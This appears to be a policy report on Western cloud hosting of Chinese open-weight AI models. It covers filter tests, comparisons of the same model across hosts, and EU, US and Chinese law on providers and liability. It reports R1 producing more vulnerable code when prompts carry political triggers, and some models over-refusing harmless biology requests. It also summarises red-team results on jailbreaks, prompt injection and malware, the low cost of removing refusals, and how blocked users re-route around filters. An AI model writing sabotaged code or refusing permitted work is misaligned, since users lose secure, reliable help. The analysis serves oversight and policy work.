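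Some evidence suggests that this sort of bias can exist in the weights themselves. The security company CrowdStrike ran the full DeepSeek-R1 from its raw weights to rule out the effect of any filters in DeepSeek's app or interface. In CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), R1 wrote vulnerable code in 19% of cases when the prompt contained no political detail, and in 27.2% when the prompt said the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. R1 also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement that China bans.

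CrowdStrike sent each model 6,050 different prompts five times each, or 30,250 per model, far more than Booz Allen did. Another AI model judged the code, and it identified vulnerable code with 91% accuracy when checked against a human on 85 answers. The result for R1 is therefore fairly solid, though CrowdStrike sells security products. But CrowdStrike used political trigger words rather than a US government user, and it didn't test Qwen3-Coder, so its result doesn't show whether Qwen3-Coder's 130% came from the weights. Someone could find out quite cheaply by downloading Qwen3-Coder and repeating Booz Allen's prompts on it.

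If the bias is in the weights, changing hosts won't remove it, and an ordinary content filter won't detect insecure code. Customers would have to find the flaws through code review and security testing, as they would with any programmer's code, but Booz Allen reports that standard security scanners missed many of them.

### Azure's filter, on and off

A tester has to send the same requests to the same hosted model with the host's filter on and off to measure what the filter contributes. PointGuard AI did this with DeepSeek-R1 on Azure. The company benefits if Microsoft's filter looks inadequate, because it sells a platform for testing and protecting AI systems and recommends it in the post about the test.

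| Type of test | Failures without the filter | Failures with it | Share of failures removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreaks | 37.6% | 5.0% | 87% |
| Toxic language | 14.8% | 4.0% | 73% |
| Leaks of training data | 32.7% | 10.0% | 69% |
| Prompt injection | 57.1% | 40.0% | 30% |
| Malware | 96.7% | 93.8% | 3% |
| Virus code | 93.3% | 93.3% | None |
| Unsafe software recommendations | 5.8% | 6.9% | None; failures rose |
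| Invented facts | 50.4% | 0% | 100% |

The last column is derived from the company's own figures. Prompt injection means inserting instructions into the text a model reads so that it follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's.

The malware result matters most for the programming assistant. It is also the easiest to believe, because Azure's default filter has no category for malicious code. On these figures, a company that left the filter on would still get working answers to nearly all requests for malicious code.

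The result for invented facts is much harder to believe. A filter for hate and violence doesn't check whether a statement is true, so it shouldn't reduce false statements at all, let alone to zero. Perhaps the filter blocked the questions for some other reason and PointGuard AI counted each blocked question as a success, or something else changed between the two runs. The company doesn't explain how it scored blocked answers or give the number of questions in each category. If blocked answers count as successes, a filter that blocked everything would get a perfect score. The test would also need harmless questions to show how many of those the filter blocks.

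The overall risk score fell only from 8.4 to 8.3 out of 10, although the filter removed most of the failures in several categories. PointGuard AI evidently gives a lot of weight to the categories where the filter did little, but it doesn't say how much.

No independent tester seems to have published a repeat of this experiment. The closest comparison is DeepSeek's own test of R1 with and without its risk control system, but that is a different filter, and DeepSeek built both the model and the filter. Microsoft could settle the question by publishing results with Content Safety on and off for the models it sells directly, since it says it has already evaluated them.

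### What filters can achieve across all hosts

Even an accurate filter protects only the traffic that passes through it. The following example uses invented numbers. Suppose people send 100,000 harmful requests to various hosts of the same model, and the model answers 60% of them. Some hosts run a filter that catches 80% of the harmful answers, and these hosts handle a quarter of the traffic. The number of harmful answers that get through is

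N × c × (1 − f × r)

where N is the number of harmful requests, c is the share that the model would answer, f is the share of requests that pass through a filter, and r is the share of harmful answers that the filter catches. With no filters at all, 60,000 answers get through. With these filters, the number is 100,000 × 0.6 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.8), or 48,000. If the same filter covered all traffic, it would be 12,000.

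| Invented case | Harmful answers that get through |
|---|---|
| No filters | 60,000 |
| 80% filter on a quarter of traffic | 48,000 |
| Perfect filter on a quarter of traffic | 45,000 |
| 80% filter on half of traffic | 36,000 |
| 80% filter on all traffic | 12,000 |
| Model answers only 30%; 80% filter on a quarter of traffic | 24,000 |

With coverage this low, persuading a few more hosts to use the filter helps much more than perfecting it. Better refusals from the developer help a lot because they apply on every host, but the developer would have to build them in before publishing the weights.

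The formula assumes that harmful requests are spread over the hosts in the same way as ordinary traffic. This is probably too optimistic, since people who want malware have a reason to look for a host without a filter. If filtered hosts received only a tenth of the harmful requests, 55,200 answers would get through, even though filters covered a quarter of all traffic.

It also assumes that a blocked user gives up. In the main example, the filters stop 12,000 answers. If all those users sent the same request to an unfiltered host of the same model, most would get what they wanted. OpenRouter can resend a blocked request automatically if the customer has listed a second model as a fallback.

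The formula also treats r as a single number, but PointGuard AI's figures suggest that it varies by kind of harm. It would be about 0.87 for jailbreaks on Azure and about 0.03 for malware. With a c of 0.967 for malware, about 93,800 of 100,000 malware requests would still get through even if every request were filtered. Calculating each kind of harm separately can deal with this. The model's share c may also vary between hosts, because some compress or retrain their copies.

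Finally, the formula counts answers and ignores how much damage each one does, so a working attack on a hospital is weighted the same as an offensive poem.

The hardest of the four numbers to find is f. Microsoft knows how many of its customers have switched Content Safety off, and Amazon knows how many have set up Guardrails, but neither appears to publish the figure for Chinese models. Without it, nobody outside the companies can calculate how much protection filters provide overall.

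### Comparing one model across hosts

Before Chinese models were common on Western clouds, researchers had begun checking whether hosts serve the same model that the developer published. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) examined 31 endpoints for four of Meta's Llama models, run by nine commercial providers in the summer of 2024. Eleven of the 31 gave answers that differed statistically from those of the weights Meta had published.

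Their method needs only ordinary access to the service:

1. The tester sends a set of prompts to the host, typically 20 to 25, and collects about ten answers to each.
2. The tester does the same with the published weights.
3. For each prompt, a program compares the answers in pairs and counts how often two answers have the same token in the same position.
4. If answers from the same source resemble each other clearly more than they resemble answers from the other source, the two are probably not running the same model in the same way.

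In simulations with altered models, this test detected the change about 77% of the time in the median case. Auditing one endpoint cost less than a dollar. At the 5% false-alarm rate that Gao and colleagues used in their simulations, the test would be expected to flag one or two of 31 endpoints even if all of them served unaltered models, but it flagged eleven. Some endpoints were further from Meta's weights than an entirely different model would have been.

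The method detects differences but doesn't show whether they affect safety. An endpoint can fail because the host compressed the model, added a hidden watermark or made a mistake in its settings, none of which necessarily makes the model more dangerous. The method was also weak at detecting mild rounding, from 32 to 16 bits per number. It is better used before a safety test, to check which model the tester is dealing with.

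In one simulation relevant to hosts that retrain models, Gao and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on programming examples and could then detect a change in how it continued Wikipedia articles, sometimes after only 42 training steps. Perplexity's work on R1's political answers was far more extensive, so it probably changed other behavior too.

The method would work well for Chinese models because their weights are public. The main obstacle is running the reference copy. For K3, this requires machines that few testers have, so most would have to use Moonshot's own service as the reference. They then couldn't tell whether a difference came from a change in the model or from a filter.

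In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) tested the safety of models offered through "shadow APIs", unofficial resellers that don't disclose where requests go. They compared a chat model from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash on three popular resellers with the same models on the developers' official services. Across the three models, the resellers' harmfulness scores ranged from below the official figure to nearly twice as high. Of 24 endpoints, 11 failed a test that tries to identify a model from its answers.

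This isn't a finding about Western clouds. Zhang and colleagues deliberately left out Azure and OpenRouter because those disclose how they route requests, and most of the resellers they found are individuals who don't publish their identity. They also note that a difference in behaviour doesn't show what caused it. But their results are a good reason to distrust any safety test that doesn't name the host. They found 187 research papers that used shadow APIs, and the results in those papers may come from a different model than the one in the title.

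Another difficulty is that refusal tests can measure the service's behaviour rather than the model's. *RefusalBench* (2026) compares how often leading models refuse requests about biological research. Refusal rates varied greatly with the company providing the interface, and Anthropic's refused far more than any other. The company's country did not predict refusals. Most of Anthropic's strict refusals carried the same safety policy code, which suggests a standard response from the service more than a judgement by the model on each request. The researchers therefore attribute the difference to how they accessed the models, not to the weights.

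They also warn against using the refusal rate to measure safety, because a model can refuse many harmless questions and still answer dangerous ones. A good model would refuse more often as the danger rises. In their comparison, DeepSeek-R1 and the Anthropic models tended to refuse different requests. A host could therefore double R1's refusal rate with a crude filter and hardly change how much dangerous help it gives.

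### What a test of hosts would need

None of these studies sent the same harmful requests to the same Chinese model on several Western hosts and on the lab's own service. Such a test would be quite simple to design. Testers would first run one model, such as DeepSeek V4, from its published weights, then use a method like that of Gao and colleagues to check whether each host is serving the same model. They would then send every host a set of dangerous requests and a set of similar-looking harmless ones, once with default settings and once with the host's recommended protections. Comparing the hosts' results under default settings would show what customers get if they change nothing.

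Providers' contracts make hosted models harder to test than they should be. Together AI forbids benchmarking, and OpenRouter requires advance permission for jailbreak tests. Anyone testing through a routing service would also have to specify the exact endpoint, or the results would mix several hosts.

Booz Allen found that the same prompt could produce a refusal on one attempt and flawed code on the next, so it repeated key tests up to 15 times. A company that tries each question once before buying learns very little. The House Committee on Homeland Security similarly worries that Chinese models may differ in ways that ordinary evaluations don't detect.

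The results also go out of date quickly. CAISI published its GLM-5.2 assessment three weeks after the model came out, which is fast for a government body, but by September Zhipu had a newer model with much stronger hacking abilities. Amazon now offers GLM 5.3 on Bedrock. A host can also change its filter or its copy of the weights without notice, so a result from July may not describe the service in December, even if the model's name is the same.

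Tests of single requests and answers also miss abuse monitoring. If a host suspends customers after the fiftieth suspicious request, a tester who sends only forty can't distinguish it from a host that never checks. To test monitoring, someone would have to open an ordinary account, with the knowledge of the host's management but not its monitoring staff, and imitate a criminal customer for several weeks until the host closed the account or the testing budget ran out.

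## What the law asks of developers, hosts and customers

An inference provider such as Baseten can agree with a customer on who pays if something goes wrong, but a contract can't change whether a legal definition applies to a company. The European Union's definitions, which are the most detailed, depend on who developed a model, who first supplied it in Europe and who has changed it since. A company that only runs someone else's model has few duties under them. It has even fewer in the United States, though Congress is considering several proposals. Chinese law mostly applies only within China.

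### Who counts as the provider in Europe

The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates models and systems separately. DeepSeek V4 is a model, and a support chatbot built on it is a system. Each has a "provider", which carries most of the duties. As the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*, whoever offers an app under its own name is the provider of the system, even if someone else provides the model.

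The provider of a model is the person or company that develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name, free or for payment. "Placing on the market" means supplying the model in the EU for the first time in the course of business. Anyone who supplies it afterwards only "makes it available".

The European Commission (2025), which enforces the rules on models, published guidelines that July on how it applies these definitions, though the EU's courts could interpret the Act differently. Under the guidelines, when a developer uploads its model to a public repository, the provider is the developer, not the company running the repository. The first supply can also happen through a cloud service, a chatbot or a phone app. The same definitions apply whether the developer is in China or the EU.

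Suppose an American cloud company runs DeepSeek V4 in a data centre in Frankfurt, and a firm in Berlin builds the programming assistant on it. The Commission's approach leads to these results:

1. DeepSeek developed V4 and put the weights on Hugging Face in April 2026, where Europeans could download them. It thereby placed V4 on the EU market and is the provider.
2. The cloud company copied the weights and sells access to them. It didn't develop V4, and V4 was already on the market, so the cloud company is not the provider.
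3. The Berlin firm sells the assistant under its own name, so it is the provider of an AI system.
4. A company whose programmers use the assistant at work is a "deployer", the Act's term for someone who uses an AI system professionally.

Qwen3 on the same cloud would give the same result, with Alibaba in DeepSeek's place.

| Party | Position under the AI Act | Main duties in this case |
|---|---|---|
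| DeepSeek | Provider of the model | Copyright policy and a public summary of the training data; much more if V4 poses "systemic risk" |
| Hugging Face | No role as regards V4 | None |
| The cloud company | No role while it sells bare access to an unmodified model | None under the rules for models |
| The Berlin firm | Provider of the AI system | Make sure people know they are dealing with an AI; strict rules if the system does something like sorting job applicants |
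| The firm's business users | Deployers | Duties concerning how they use the system |

Under the Act, a cloud's customer may be a provider, a deployer or both, since "customer" isn't itself a legal role. Airbnb, for instance, would be both if its Qwen assistant served travellers in Europe, because it built the assistant and uses it.

The Act also has rules for importers and distributors, but it defines those roles only for AI systems. A cloud that sells only access to a model therefore fits neither definition, although it controls the default filter, the logs and the customer's account. A regulator could argue that a hosted model with a chat window and a filter is a system, which would make the cloud its provider. This argument is stronger for a cloud's test chat page than for a plain API, because the Act treats a user interface as one of the things that turn a model into a system.

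### What the labs owe, and the open-source exemption

The European Commission's *General FAQ* lists the ordinary duties of a model's provider. The provider must keep technical documentation, including an account of how it developed the model, and show this to the Commission's AI Office on request. It must also give information to companies that build on the model, have a copyright policy, and publish a summary of its training data. A provider outside the EU normally has to appoint a representative there before it supplies the model.

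A provider that publishes its model under a free and open licence is exempt from the documentation duties, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), but must still provide a copyright policy and a training summary. It doesn't need a representative either. For the Berlin firm, this means DeepSeek can lawfully leave safety results out of V4's documentation, unless V4 is a systemic-risk model. The exemption suits researchers who share a small model for free, but is less suitable when thousands of companies rely on a model whose developer tells them almost nothing about how it behaves.

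To qualify for the EU AI Act's open-source exemption, a licence must let people use, change and pass on the model. It can't limit them to research, set a threshold for the number of users or make some commercial users buy a licence. DeepSeek's MIT licence and Alibaba's Apache 2.0 licence clearly qualify. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 almost certainly doesn't, because larger hosts have to sign a separate agreement. Moonshot therefore has to give the AI Office and European customers documentation that DeepSeek may not have to provide.

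A licence can include reasonable safety restrictions, such as a ban on high-risk uses, and still qualify for the exemption if the restrictions don't discriminate between users. DeepSeek and Alibaba could therefore forbid hosts to serve versions of their models with the refusals removed, and would probably keep the exemption.

A lab can also lose the exemption by making money from the model. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu, charging for hosted access is one sign of this, but optional paid services are acceptable if the full model stays free. DeepSeek sells access to V4 on its own servers and gives away the weights, so its paid access seems closer to an optional service, though the Commission might disagree.

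### Systemic risk

The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk. The Commission presumes that it does if training took at least 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A rough formula for this is

operations ≈ 6 × A × T

where A is the number of parameters the model uses for each token and T is the number of training tokens. The factor of six comes from about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and four to work out the correction.

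Kimi K3 uses 104 billion parameters per token, so it would reach the threshold at about 16 trillion training tokens. DeepSeek trained V3, a much smaller model from late 2024, on 14.8 trillion tokens. Reinforcement learning and generating synthetic training data also count toward the threshold, so K3 is very probably above it, although Moonshot would have to supply the actual figure.

The provider of such a model must test it, assess and reduce its risks, protect it against theft, and track and report serious incidents. The provider must also notify the Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the threshold, or of reasonably foreseeing that it will. It can argue that the model isn't among the most capable, but it must prove this, and its duties continue while the Commission decides.

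A provider can't avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. The European Commission accepts safeguards as part of managing risk, but not as evidence that the risk is absent. This makes sense for open-weight models in particular, because someone else can remove the safeguards the day after release.

The Commission may also designate a model below the threshold because of its abilities or impact, either on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel. Zhipu's newest model could be a candidate because of the American findings on its hacking ability, regardless of how much computing power Zhipu used.

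If Moonshot is the provider of a systemic-risk model, it must keep track of serious incidents. But it can't see incidents on a European cloud that protects its customers' privacy, and a host that isn't a provider has no duty under the Act to tell Moonshot about them.

### If the lab excludes Europe

Some labs use licence terms to try to stay out of the EU. Tencent, for example, wrote into its licence for several Hunyuan models that the licence doesn't apply in the EU, the UK or South Korea.

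Under the Commission's guidelines, a lab normally remains the model's provider even if it first supplied the model outside the EU and another company later built it into a product for Europeans. The lab avoids this only if it has ruled out EU distribution and use "in a clear and unequivocal way", including use inside other companies' products. In that case, the company that builds the product is the provider of both the product and the model.

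This could be very hard on a small firm. The Berlin company would have to publish a summary of the training data for a model it had no part in training, and the lab would have no reason to help. The company would probably also be in breach of the licence.

The guidelines are less clear about a cloud that sells such a model from Frankfurt without building anything on it. The cloud would be the first to supply the model in the EU, but didn't develop it, and the guidelines transfer the lab's role only to a company that integrates the model into a system. Read literally, they assign the duties to the cloud's customer rather than the cloud. A regulator might well reject that reading, since the cloud chose to offer the model and is far better placed than the customer to answer questions about it. The Commission says its examples still require case-by-case assessment.

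None of this arises for DeepSeek V4 or the open Qwen3 models, whose licences exclude nobody.

### When changing a model makes a company its provider

A company that modifies someone else's model becomes the provider of the new version only if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The Commission's indicator of such a change is whether the modification took more than a third of the computing power used to train the original.

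| What the modifier knows about the original model | Threshold for the modification |
|---|---|
| It knows the training compute or can estimate it | One third of that amount |
| It can't estimate it, and the model poses systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations |
| It can't estimate it, and the model doesn't pose systemic risk | About 3.3 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations |

These thresholds are high. Perplexity's retraining of R1 can serve as an example, with invented figures for the training data. If the company used 100,000 examples of 2,000 tokens each, or 200 million tokens, the work would take about 8 × 10<sup>20</sup> operations, even if all of R1's 671 billion parameters were in use for every token. That is about a fortieth of the lowest threshold in the table. By this measure, a company could therefore remove R1's political refusals and sell the result under a new name without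 becoming its provider.

Removing safety refusals is also cheap. Bot Mutiny reports the House committees' figure of $4,400 for cutting the refusal rate of Zhipu's newest model from about 95% to between 3% and 6%. On the rough assumptions that a chip costs $2 an hour and does 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful operations a second, $4,400 buys about 3 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, which is a tenth of the lowest threshold and about a thousandth of the threshold for systemic-risk models.

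The Commission's compute indicator misses the changes that matter most for safety. It works quite well for new abilities, which usually take a lot of training, but very little training can remove a model's caution. The general test mentions systemic risk, and the Commission calls the compute figure only "indicative", so it could still treat a host that strips a model's refusals as the provider. But a company that checked only the figure would conclude that it had no duties. The Commission expects few modifications to reach the threshold at present and says it may change its approach.

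Anysphere is a more natural candidate for provider. If it used more than a third as much computing power on Composer 2 as Moonshot had used on the base model, it is the provider of Composer 2 in Europe. Its documentation, training summary and copyright policy would cover only what it added. But if the base model posed systemic risk, Anysphere would have to meet all the duties for systemic-risk models.

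It can also be unclear who modified a model. A customer who fine-tunes one through a programming interface supplies the examples but never holds the weights. The Commission says control of the weights may be an important factor in deciding whether the original provider or a downstream company modified the model. By that reasoning, Microsoft might be the modifier when a customer fine-tunes Qwen-32B on Azure. This will rarely matter while the threshold is so high.

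### The Commission's powers since August 2026

The duties on model providers began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained its enforcement powers a year later. It can now demand information from providers, order them to reduce risks or withdraw a model, and fine them up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

DeepSeek published V4 after the duties began, so V4 should have complied from the start. Models already on the market by then, such as R1 and the first Qwen3 models, have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

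It is unclear whether the Commission has used its new powers on a Chinese lab or a host of its models. The Act directs orders under these powers at providers, and a provider can't retrieve the copies in Frankfurt. If a lab didn't cooperate, the host would be the easiest company to reach, but the rules on models give the Commission the least power over it. Officials could ask the host to stop offering the model voluntarily, and a large cloud with other business before the Commission might agree.

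### Who compensates an injured person

The EU's new Product Liability Directive may help some people harmed by a model get compensation, which fines under the AI Act don't provide. It covers products that companies place on the market after 9 December 2026, the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

The directive treats software as a product, including AI systems and software used over the internet. An injured person has to show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can presume either point in some cases, for example if the company refuses to disclose relevant evidence. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, the person can also claim against the importer or the manufacturer's EU representative. A company that substantially modifies a product becomes the manufacturer of the modified version.

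If the Berlin firm sold a health chatbot instead of a programming assistant, and the chatbot told someone to take a dangerous dose of a medicine, the firm would be liable as the chatbot's manufacturer. V4 would be a component, and the maker and importer of a defective component are normally liable too.

The cloud company might be that importer, since it took a model from a Chinese developer and supplied it commercially in the EU. It could argue that DeepSeek had already supplied V4 to Europeans directly through Hugging Face, or that it sells a service and didn't import anything. Courts haven't settled this. A cloud company that sells a hosted model under its own brand would have a harder time avoiding responsibility, because a company that presents itself as a product's manufacturer counts as one.

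DeepSeek itself may escape liability, because the directive excludes free and open-source software that its developer supplies outside a commercial activity. A company that builds such software into a commercial product is still liable for its defects. The exclusion may not cover V4, since DeepSeek publishes the weights without the training data and earns money from the same model on its own servers. In practice, an injured European would probably sue the Berlin firm and perhaps the cloud before trying to collect from a company in Hangzhou.

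Contracts that make customers responsible for everything a model produces would not protect a company against an injured person's claim, because the directive forbids companies to limit their liability to victims by contract. Baseten or Amazon could still use those clauses to recover the compensation from a customer able to pay it.

The directive wouldn't help most victims of the password stealer. It covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of private data. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, such as money taken from a bank account with a stolen password, and companies can't claim under it. Those victims would have to rely on ordinary national law, which usually requires them to prove fault.

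### American law in force

No general federal statute sets safety duties for companies that develop or host AI models. The two best-known state laws, in California and New York, apply to companies that train very large models.

California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It defines a "frontier developer" as someone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Frontier developers must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and can be fined up to $1 million per violation. The law also protects employees who report dangers.

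Under SB 53, a host that has not trained any models is not a frontier developer. Microsoft or Amazon may be one because of models it trained, but its duties would apply to those models and not to the DeepSeek copies it hosts. If a customer used DeepSeek on Amazon Bedrock in a serious attack, the law wouldn't require Amazon to report it.

SB 53 may not cover the Chinese labs. By the same rough formula, K3 would have needed about 160 trillion training tokens to reach the law's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations. Moonshot may have made up some of the difference with reinforcement learning, but K3 could easily count as a systemic-risk model in Europe and still fall below California's threshold.

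New York's RAISE Act, which is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, follows the Californian law closely. It too applies to large developers of frontier models, so it doesn't cover a host that only runs them.

California's AB 2013 can also apply to hosts that retrain models. It requires anyone who develops or "substantially modifies" a generative AI system for public use to publish information about the training data. Fine-tuning can count as substantial modification if it materially changes how the system works. The law has no compute threshold, so a Californian search company that retrained R1 today would probably have to publish some information, even though it would have no duties as a modifier under the EU's test.

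General law applies to hosts as well. Federal consumer law forbids deceptive claims about a model's safety, which could matter to companies that advertise built-in protections or "rigorous" testing. A victim can also sue a host for negligence, and under California's AB 316, a defendant that developed, modified or used an AI can't defend itself by arguing that the AI acted autonomously. But the victim must still show that the host owed a duty of care and broke it. This would be much easier to argue against a host that ignored repeated warnings about a customer than against one that had promised never to look at what its customers do.

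According to a commentary in War on the Rocks, "no one bears responsibility" at present for harm from hosting or publishing open weights. This slightly overstates the law, since a negligence claim is possible, but it probably describes what a victim could expect in practice.

In October 2026 the Department of Homeland Security banned DeepSeek technology from the IT systems of all federal civilian agencies, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026). The order applies only to those agencies, so hosts can still sell DeepSeek models to everyone else. The phrase "DeepSeek technology" seems broad enough to cover a copy on an American cloud, where DeepSeek receives no data, but that depends on the order's exact terms.

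### Zhipu and the Entity List

The US Commerce Department put Zhipu on its Entity List in January 2025, but the listing doesn't make it illegal to host Zhipu's GLM models. It requires a licence to send Zhipu goods, software or technology that fall under US export rules. It doesn't forbid receiving anything from the company, and downloading public weights sends nothing controlled to Zhipu. Amazon sells GLM models on Bedrock, evidently on the same understanding.

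The list limits how closely a host and Zhipu can work together. An American host that found a fault in GLM could probably describe it in a public post, since export rules generally don't apply to published information. It might need a licence to send Zhipu unpublished code for running the model faster on Nvidia chips, or technical files from a customer whose requests had triggered the fault, and the government could well refuse to grant one. A cautious legal department may bar engineers from talking to Zhipu at all. That would be bad for safety, because a host that finds a dangerous flaw is one of the developer's best sources of information.

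Being on the Entity List would matter more for a lab that wanted revenue and data from its hosts, as Moonshot reportedly does for K3. If Moonshot were added to the list, a host could still pay it, because a payment isn't an export, but the host might need a licence to send it customers' technical data.

Two other federal powers would affect hosting much more directly:

| Measure | What it restricts | Effect on a US host of the company's model |
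|---|---|---|
| Entity List | Sending controlled goods, software and technology to the company | Can download and sell the model, but has to be careful about what it sends back |
| Blocking sanctions | Nearly all dealings with the company and its property | Can't sign agreements with it or pay it; use of weights already public would be legally uncertain |
| Commerce's powers over foreign technology in US supply chains | Use or sale of the technology in the United States | Could have to stop serving the model |

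In 2024 the US Commerce Department used its supply-chain powers to ban the Russian security company Kaspersky from selling its software in the US. It could try the same with Chinese open-weight models, but that ban would be harder to enforce because anyone can copy them for free.

### What the House committees recommend

The recommendations in the congressional report of November 2026 are not binding. Bot Mutiny, which reviewed part of the report, found no allegation that Airbnb, DoorDash or Anysphere had broken a law. The House Committee on Homeland Security and the Select Committee on China grouped their recommendations under five headings: building an American alternative, "Know What Is Running", sharing threat information and strengthening defences, imposing costs on companies that illicitly copy American models, and setting lasting rules with allies.

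"Know What Is Running" is the most relevant heading for hosts, and two of the proposals that Smalley (2026) reports in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* fit under it. One is a standard for recording where a model comes from. The other is an AI bill of materials, which lists the models and other parts inside a product. The last column of the table gives each proposal's likely effect on a host.

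| Proposal | Likely effect on a host |
|---|---|
| A standard for a model's provenance | It would have to record the base model and any changes, including its own |
| An AI bill of materials | Its customers would ask it for this information |
| No Chinese-developed models in federal systems or contract work, with narrow waivers | It would have to keep them out of services for the government, and possibly more |
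| No Chinese-developed models in high-risk functions of critical infrastructure | It would need to know what some customers use a model for |
| Systematic evaluation of Chinese models | It would have test results to give to customers |

The provenance records would add little work for the big clouds, because Azure and Bedrock already show the developer's name on their models. They would make more difference for companies that build products on those models. Anysphere would have had to disclose from the beginning that Composer 2 was built on a Moonshot model, and a traveller, or at least a regulator, might learn that Alibaba had trained the model behind Airbnb's assistant. The records wouldn't show how safe a service is, though, because they would be the same for a host with a strict filter as for one with none.

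The reach of the contracting ban would depend on its wording. A narrow version would forbid contractors to use Chinese models on government work. Congress chose a broader rule for Huawei's equipment in 2018, when it barred agencies from contracting with companies that used the equipment in their own systems, even for unrelated work. A similar rule for AI models would force Microsoft and Amazon to choose between federal contracts and offering DeepSeek, and they would readily choose the contracts. The inquiry's frequent comparisons with Huawei make a broad rule conceivable, but the narrow waiver process suggests that the committees have specific uses in mind.

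The ban for critical infrastructure raises another problem. A host that runs a model under zero retention doesn't know whether a power company is using it to write newsletters or to control a substation. The host would have to rely on the customer's word or restrict sales by industry.

Neither ban would affect Airbnb's support assistant, because the company doesn't operate critical infrastructure such as a power grid. The committees' case studies covered only companies that use the models or build products on them, although the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) had said in July that it was also examining how the models are "repackaged, deployed, or made available" to American companies. A study of one large host would have given the committees better evidence on who filters and monitors traffic to the models.

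### Bills and draft rules

Several proposals in Washington could affect hosts indirectly, but none, as described so far, would require a host to add a filter to a Chinese model or look for abuse of it.

Representative Bill Huizenga's draft bill would have the government identify Chinese and Russian entities that improperly extract results from American models, according to Bloomberg's *US House to Weigh Penalties on AI Model Copying by Chinese Firms* (2026). The government would then consider putting them on the Commerce Department's blacklist or using a 1977 emergency economic powers law, the usual basis for blocking sanctions. The second option is the one that could stop American hosts from dealing with a lab such as Moonshot. PBS reported that the House Foreign Affairs Committee unanimously backed a bill to create a process for identifying such companies. China's foreign ministry calls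 the American accusations groundless.

Representatives John Moolenaar and Josh Gottheimer are leading a bill that would help cloud companies flag suspicious customers and report misuse, according to the Select Committee on the CCP's *Moolenaar, Gottheimer Lead Bipartisan Legislation To Close Loophole* (2026). The bill aims to stop Chinese companies from renting advanced chips to train their models, so it would not cover an American customer who misuses a Chinese model. A cloud company that has built a system for reporting suspicious training runs could presumably extend it to suspicious requests to the models it hosts, if Congress or its own managers asked for that.

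Another bill would promote American open-source models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026). This might lead some customers to switch models, but it would not change what a host must do for customers who keep using Chinese ones.

The General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, has drafted a contract clause on AI. Companies including Microsoft and Nvidia objected that it might exclude open-source AI, as Will (2026) reports in *Revised GSA AI clause hasn't fully calmed industry concerns*. If it did, it would exclude American open-weight models as well as Chinese ones, and work against the committees' plan to build an American alternative.

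### How far Chinese law reaches

China's Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, apply to services for the public in mainland China. They exclude companies that develop or use the technology without offering it to the Chinese public. DeepSeek's app in China must comply, but Amazon's copy of R1 in Virginia doesn't have to unless it serves people in China. Chinese authorities can act against foreign services that serve people there.

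The measures still influence what reaches Western hosts. A lab that offers a model to the Chinese public has to assess its security and register it with the authorities, and its service must follow Chinese content rules. Under an official standard, the service should refuse at least 95% of test questions that call for refusal. The rules apply to the whole service, so a lab can comply by training refusals, including political ones, into the weights or by using a filter that stays in China. DeepSeek relied heavily on such a filter for R1.

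Beijing may also decide to keep more of its models at home. Officials met leading technology companies in mid-2026 about possibly restricting overseas access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026), which relied on three people familiar with the talks. The restrictions were only under discussion. They couldn't remove V4 from a server in Frankfurt, and the MIT licence would still let the host sell it. But they might stop DeepSeek from publishing a corrected version, leaving the host's engineers to repair known faults in an ageing model themselves.

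## What hosting does to the developers' safety pledges

Chinese labs have made public safety promises that go further than their licences. A lab can keep some of these promises before it releases a model, for example by testing it. Others only make sense if the lab still runs the model after release, and it doesn't run models hosted on Bedrock or Azure.

### Who signed what

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies signed the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments* of the China AI Industry Alliance, an industry body guided by China's Ministry of Industry and Information Technology. Each company promises to set up a safety team, manage risks, test its models, protect data, secure its infrastructure, be open about what its models can and can't do, and carry out safety research. The commitments are voluntary, and there is no penalty for breaking them.

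The other main set of promises dates from a summit in Seoul in May 2024, where companies agreed to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025. The framework would set thresholds, or levels of risk the company considers intolerable, and explain how the company would stay below them. If the company couldn't stay below them, it would not develop or deploy the model at all. Zhipu was the only Chinese company among the sixteen original signatories, which included Amazon and Microsoft. Two more Chinese developers, MiniMax and 01.ai, joined in February 2025, MLex (2025) reported.

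| Lab | Chinese commitments of December 2024 | Seoul commitments | Its own published safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Signed | Not signed | None by June 2026 |
| Alibaba | Signed | Not signed | None by June 2026 |
| Zhipu | Signed | Signed in May 2024 | None by June 2026 |
| MiniMax | Signed | Signed in February 2025 | None by October 2025 |
| Moonshot AI | Not among the first signatories | Not signed | Unclear |

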